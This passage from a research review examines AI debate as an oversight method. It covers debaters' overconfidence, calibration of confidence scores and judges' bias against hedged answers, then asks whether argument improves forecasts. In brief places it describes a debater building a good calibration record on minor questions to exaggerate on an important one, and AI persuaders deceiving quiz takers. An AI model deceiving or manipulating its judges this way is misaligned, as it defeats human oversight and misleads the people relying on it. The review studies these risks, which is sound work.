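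In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with at least 75% confidence. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, which is a little too strong. Neither model had seen the other's final speech when it gave its last estimate, so two reasonable debaters could occasionally both be this optimistic, but not in most debates.

The researchers also had each model debate a copy of itself under three sets of conditions:

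| Debate against a copy | Average confidence at the start | Average confidence at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private estimates | 64% | 75% |
| Estimates shown to both sides | 64% | 74% |
| Models told their chance is exactly 50% | 50% | 57% |

Making the estimates public didn't reduce overconfidence. Telling the models the right number reduced it a lot, but their confidence still rose as they argued. Developers can't use this method on the drug question itself, because they don't know the right number in advance.

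A debater's confidence that it will win is also different from its confidence that its claim is true. It could expect to persuade the judge that a drug will succeed while privately putting the chance of success at 70%. But a model that becomes more confident in its case after hearing good objections is unlikely to revise its probabilities well during a debate.

### Does calibrating the debaters help?

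*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) tested calibration in cooperative debates. Two models answered a question, then read each other's reasoning and revised their answers over two more rounds, with no outside judge. In some versions, each model also stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the system used the more confident model's answer if they still disagreed. Without confidence scores, the system settled disagreements at random.

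Lin and Hooi tested two pairs of models on four sets of questions, and stating confidence raised accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons. Part of this gain must come from settling disagreements better, but the individual models also gave more accurate final answers when the scores were calibrated.

They then calibrated the scores by checking how often each model had been right on separate questions. One method, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve that converts stated confidence into a probability. It beat the uncalibrated scores in six comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. Another method, histogram binning, groups similar scores and replaces each with the accuracy of its group. It did worse than no calibration in seven of the eight. Here are the results for GPT-4o-mini paired with Llama-3.1-70B:

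| Questions | No confidence stated | Uncalibrated | Platt scaling | Histogram binning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIGGSM (arithmetic) | 62.1% | 60.8% | 65.5% | 62.0% |
| Big-Bench-Hard (reasoning) | 73.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% | 75.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% | 80.5% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 69.3% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 72.0% |

Calibration can fail to help because scores settle a disagreement correctly only when the model with the right answer is the more confident one. If binning gives all of a model's answers nearly the same score, those scores are no more useful than always stating the base rate.

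These models were also cooperating, and some of their instructions were to pay special attention to each other's confidence. A competing debater could exploit a listener who followed the same instruction.

### Remedies with some evidence

Showing judges a debater's past calibration is the obvious remedy, but people may not make full use of it. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) compared an ideal reasoner's decisions with those of people who judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. One adviser was as accurate as the participant but 20 points more confident on average.

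In the first experiment, people worked with each adviser for 54 rounds and learned the right answer every time. They discounted the more confident advisers, but only about 40% as much as the ideal reasoner did. In the second experiment, people were shown each adviser's accuracy, average confidence and how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but the errors persisted. The errors did little harm with the overconfident adviser, though. In the first experiment, people's final accuracy with that adviser was only 3 points below the ideal reasoner's, a gap that could be due to chance.

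Software could make the correction instead, turning Bob's 95% into 70% before the judge sees it. Lin and Hooi used Platt scaling to do this for cooperating models, and it usually helped a little. It would be less reliable with debaters who want to win, since Bob could build a good record on minor questions and then exaggerate on an important one.

Requiring debaters to give numerical probabilities doesn't by itself stop judges from favoring the more confident one. The advisers in the stock and weight experiments gave numbers, and people still favored the more confident advisers when they couldn't easily check their accuracy. But keeping a record of debaters' accuracy does require numbers, because nobody can score "fairly likely" without first deciding what it means.

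Developers can also correct AI judges directly. Lee and colleagues found that better prompts reduced the bias against hedges without removing it. Kharchenko and colleagues tried three other methods, which worked well for some models but didn't change the bias in others, or increased it.

Fein and colleagues ran each reward model on hedged and direct versions of the same answers and calculated the average difference in its internal activations. They then removed the component of the activations along that average difference whenever the model scored an answer. Afterwards, the models scored direct answers higher on questions where they could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't. Accuracy on a separate general benchmark did not fall significantly. This is the most promising fix for AI judges so far, although the team tested it on single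 answers, not debates.

Choosing thoughtful people as judges might help too, but the evidence conflicts. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is very certain. But in Price and Stone's third experiment, people who enjoy thinking seemed to prefer the overconfident adviser more strongly than others did.

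### Remedies without a direct test

Unlike a single adviser, a debater faces an opponent who can attack overclaiming. Alice could ask Bob which evidence takes him from 70% to 95%, and point out that he has mentioned none of the similar drugs that failed. The witness experiments suggest this could work if she catches him in a clear mistake. But a judge can't tell that 95% is a mistake just by looking at it, and none of these experiments had an opponent challenge a probability.

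The tactic could also hurt honest debaters. In the car accident experiment, the confident witness lost credibility over a detail that had nothing to do with the accident. A dishonest debater could search a long, careful case for one confident mistake and use it to discredit everything else. Judges would need instructions to ask how much each mistake matters to the conclusion.

Developers could also keep the probabilities out of the speeches. Each debater would enter a number in a separate field, and software would remove phrases such as "I'm not sure" before an AI judge read the arguments. This should prevent the judge from penalizing hedged wording, but the judge might still prefer the debater with the more extreme number.

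Another proposal is to train judges on debates that pit calibrated claims against exaggerated ones, and to score the judges' credences once the outcomes are known. Michael and colleagues scored their human judges in a similar way, and the judges were still overconfident at their highest credences. But those debates gave the judges no practice in choosing between 70% and 95%.

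## Does arguing improve forecasts of real events?

Forecasting questions would give judges practice with debates in which the facts are known only as probabilities. The answer is uncertain while the debaters argue, and once the question resolves, researchers can score every probability anyone gave.

Almost all the research on arguing about forecasts tests cooperative deliberation, in which forecasters share their reasoning and then revise their own forecasts. Nobody has to defend a side, and there is no judge. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which opposed debaters argue about unresolved questions before a judge and researchers score the judge's probability.

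### Arguing has to beat averaging

A group can improve its forecasts without any discussion. Suppose three people give 60%, 70% and 80% to an event that then happens. Their Brier losses are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, which average about 0.097. The average of their forecasts is 70%, which has a loss of only 0.09. Under the Brier score, this always works the same way:

loss of the average forecast = average loss − variance of the forecasts.

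So averaging helps whenever the forecasters disagree, even if none of them learns anything.

Averaging several agents' forecasts can improve accuracy without any arguing. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues gave AI agents 1,367 questions about events in late 2025. Two runs of a Claude Opus 4.6 agent each had a Brier score of 0.130 (lower is better), a Gemini 3.1 Pro agent 0.141 and a GPT-5.4 agent 0.152. These scores average 0.138, but the mean of the four forecasts scored 0.125, better than any single agent. A discussion among these agents would therefore have to score below 0.125 to show that arguing helps more than averaging.

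### Models that read each other's reasoning

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) compares AI models' forecasts before and after cooperative deliberation, using 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. In each group, three models each gave a probability, read the other two models' forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. Some groups had one copy each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one model. Group members received either the same background information or a different piece each.

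The table shows scores for the group's median forecast before and after deliberation. Log loss is the negative of the log score, calculated here with natural logs. Lower is better in every column.

| Group | Brier before | Brier after | Log loss before | Log loss after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different models, different information | 0.153 | 0.145 | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Different models, same information | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.501 | 0.481 |
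| Same model, different information | 0.169 | 0.170 | 0.517 | 0.525 |
| Same model, same information | 0.171 | 0.177 | 0.525 | 0.545 |

Deliberation slightly improved forecasts by groups of different models but not by groups of copies of the same model. Only the improvement for different models with the same information was statistically significant (p = 0.014 for the Brier score). That result is borderline, because Schneider and Schramm ran four comparisons without adjusting for the number of tests, and a standard adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125. Deliberation made no clear difference to calibration.

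We can't learn much about pooling evidence from the experiment. The background information hadn't measurably improved the models' forecasts, so they had little to gain by sharing it. The models also saw each other's forecasts, so part of the gain could have come from moving toward the group's average rather than from weighing arguments.

Deliberation can also make AI systems less accurate. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested groups of models on a related task, deciding from evidence how prediction markets should resolve. Combining the models' independent answers improved accuracy modestly, but deliberation reduced it. The models often made the same mistakes, and every multi-agent method failed on the same 14% of the questions.

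### Giving each model different evidence

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tried to make deliberation more useful by giving each model something different to contribute. Their system, InfoDelphi, is also cooperative. In the main experiments, it used three copies of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and worked as follows:

1. All three copies receive the more relevant half of the documents about a question. The system divides the other half among them, so each copy reads about two thirds of the total.
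2. Each copy makes a forecast and writes an argument that cites its documents.
3. The copies read each other's arguments and the cited documents, but not each other's probabilities, and then forecast again.
4. The system averages the new forecasts and adjusts the result toward 30%. It moves averages above 30% half of the way and averages below 30% one fifth of the way, because the models tend to overestimate how often things happen.

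The team tested InfoDelphi on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 231 from FutureX, a set of forecasting questions for AI agents. Its Brier scores were 0.1575 and 0.2006, 13% and 18% better than the best of nine competing methods. On both sets, the best competitor was "standard debate", which is also cooperative despite its name. Three copies read all the documents, exchange forecasts and reasons, and then revise their forecasts.

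The team then removed one part of InfoDelphi at a time. These are the Brier scores on the Polymarket questions:

| Version | Before the adjustment toward 30% | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 0.1647 | 0.1575 |
| Documents divided at random | 0.1665 | 0.1586 |
| Copies exchange only numbers | 0.1687 | 0.1585 |
| No discussion | 0.1698 | 0.1596 |
| Copies read everything and see each other's forecasts | 0.1815 | 0.1650 |

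Much of the 13% lead came from the adjustment toward 30%. When the team applied the same adjustment to standard debate, InfoDelphi's lead fell to about 5% on the Polymarket questions and 3% on FutureX, and either difference could be due to chance. The discussion itself improved the unadjusted score by only 0.005, which could also be due to chance.

Before the adjustment, InfoDelphi's whole advantage disappeared when every copy read the same documents and saw the others' forecasts. Li, Tao and colleagues conclude that different evidence is the main source of the gain. But they also found that on the Polymarket questions, copies that read the same documents and exchanged only arguments, without numbers, scored 0.1649, almost exactly the same as the full system. The harm on those questions therefore seems to have come from seeing each other's numbers. On FutureX, hiding the numbers hardly helped,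 and copies with the same evidence scored 0.2426, compared with 0.2212 for copies with different evidence.

None of the nine competing methods did better than always forecasting the base rate, which was 23.2% on the Polymarket questions and would have scored 0.1782. Nobody could have known the exact rate in advance, but it is an undemanding standard, and InfoDelphi beat it on both sets of questions even without the adjustment.

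One question was whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say "Nervous" on *Saturday Night Live*. Two copies gave this about a 70% chance, because she had used the word in a recent interview. The third gave it 22%, on the grounds that any particular word is unlikely to come up in a short broadcast. After reading each other's arguments, all three gave estimates below 30%, and she didn't say the word. In standard debate, where each copy had read everything, the group's final estimate was 68%.

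Discussion didn't help when the documents lacked the crucial fact. The copies were asked whether the football player Jaelan Phillips would change teams before a deadline, and none had seen any report of trade talks. They started at 18%, 18% and 27%. Discussion gave them no new information, but they became more confident that he would stay and agreed on 12–14% before his team traded him.

### Why shared evidence leaves little to learn

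Two ideal reasoners who start with the same beliefs and read the same evidence will reach the same probability. So neither can tell the other anything useful, and averaging their forecasts changes nothing.

Copies of a language model tend to make the same mistakes. If one striking document misleads all of them, they will agree with one another's mistaken forecasts. In the team's experiments, one round of discussion among copies with the same evidence removed about three quarters of their disagreement and left their errors almost perfectly correlated.

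Li, Tao and colleagues also give a simple model in which every document adds an independent error of equal variance, and each agent averages the documents it reads. Suppose there are twenty documents and three agents. If the agents share ten documents and divide the other ten, the variance of their average error is 1/16 of the variance from a single document. If each agent read the same number of documents but they all read the same ones, it would be 1/13.3. If every agent read all twenty, it would be lower still, at 1/20. The model therefore favors dividing the evidence only when agents have limited time or space for reading. InfoDelphi's advantage over agents that read everything must come from something outside this model, such as the tendency of copies of the same agent to be misled by the same document or to follow each other's numbers.

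Forecasters with the same documents can still correct each other if one has overlooked something. Liptay and colleagues describe a question about whether Nigeria's university lecturers would strike for at least a week in late 2025. The Claude Opus 4.6 agent gave a probability of 72%, relying heavily on the union president's threat that the next phase "will be total". But he had also said at the same press conference that the union would meet again before deciding when to begin. The agent had noted this during its research but left it out of its final analysis, an omission that an opponent with the same documents could have pointed out. A stronger forecasting system gave 30%, and no such strike took place.

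Shared evidence is also less of a problem in a judged debate than in cooperative deliberation, where forecasters need to learn from each other. A judge can learn from the debaters even if neither debater learns anything. Dividing the evidence, as InfoDelphi does, could even backfire in a debate, because opposed debaters could hide whatever hurt their case.

### Human forecasting teams

The best-known evidence that discussion helps people forecast comes from the Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania group that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Some worked alone and others in teams. Teammates could share information and discuss the reasons for their beliefs (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014, *Psychological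 Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*).

Teams performed about 10% better than individuals, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*. The project used Brier's original scale, but the percentage improvement would be the same on either scale.

The teammates were cooperating, not debating, and arguing may explain only part of the improvement. Teammates could also share news that others had missed, or simply move toward the team's average. People may also have had more to learn from each other than copies of a model do, since they had different backgrounds and had read different things.

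### Paying people to persuade

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament that came closer to a contest between opposing views. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 89 experts forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The organizers rewarded them for accuracy and for writing persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The tournament had no judge, and nobody had to defend an assigned side.

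The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. We can't tell from this alone whether the arguments failed. People should keep their views if they have already considered the other side's evidence, and many of the questions concerned events decades away, so their outcomes can't yet show who was right.

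By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule of always predicting no change. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

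Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On four questions about AI performance in mathematics and other tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. On a yes-or-no question, raising the forecast from 9.7% to 24.6% for an event that occurs cuts the Brier loss from 0.82 to 0.57. The superforecasters would therefore have done better on these questions by listening to the experts. But all four questions depended on how fast AI improved, so they provide much weaker evidence about which group to believe than four independent questions would.

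Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks, so neither side had a much better record for participants to defer to. The Institute's summary compares groups of people and ways of combining their forecasts, not forecasts before and after discussion, so it doesn't show whether four months of arguing made anyone more accurate.

### Opposed debaters on open questions

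The experiments closest to debates about uncertain events used other kinds of questions. In 2026, Carro and colleagues had AI debaters argue opposing sides before human and AI judges, but the debates were about settled facts. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares fixed-side debate with a cooperative search for the answer, both before a weaker judge, but uses difficult reasoning problems. It includes only questions on which the two expert models disagreed before they were assigned sides. This would also be sensible for forecasting debates, since two models that already give an event the same 70% probability have no dispute for the judge to settle.

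*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) included forecasting questions in a quiz that also covered trivia and illusions. Each quiz taker heard from one persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with an incentive to persuade, so the setup was closer to consultancy than to debate. Accuracy rose when persuaders argued for the right answer and fell when they argued for a wrong one. Deceptive human persuaders reduced accuracy to 62.4%, about 8 points below that of people who took the quiz alone, and Claude had larger effects in both directions. These figures combine all question types and measure how often people answered correctly, not how good their probability estimates were.

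There is some reason to expect an opponent to improve forecasts. Liptay and colleagues built a forecasting system that scored 0.119 on their questions, better than the 0.125 from averaging four agents. Attention to how the forecast might be wrong was among the three most prominent features in 38% of the system's explanations, compared with 4–10% for the individual agents. An opponent could force a debater to consider how their forecast might be wrong, though the comparison doesn't show that doing so caused the better forecasts.

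Researchers could test opposed debate without waiting for new events. Liptay and colleagues saved about 15 million web pages from before their questions resolved, so debaters can research each question as if its outcome were still unknown. This works only if the models didn't learn the outcomes in training. The team excluded Claude Opus 4.7 because it had a later training cutoff and showed signs of knowing some answers. Newer models would have to be tested on questions that resolved more recently.

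Researchers would also need many questions. In Schneider and Schramm's experiment, deliberation among different models with the same information improved Brier scores by 0.009. If debate improved judges' scores by that much, and the improvement varied as much from question to question, researchers would need about 250 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need about 1,000 if it varied as much as it did when the models had different information.
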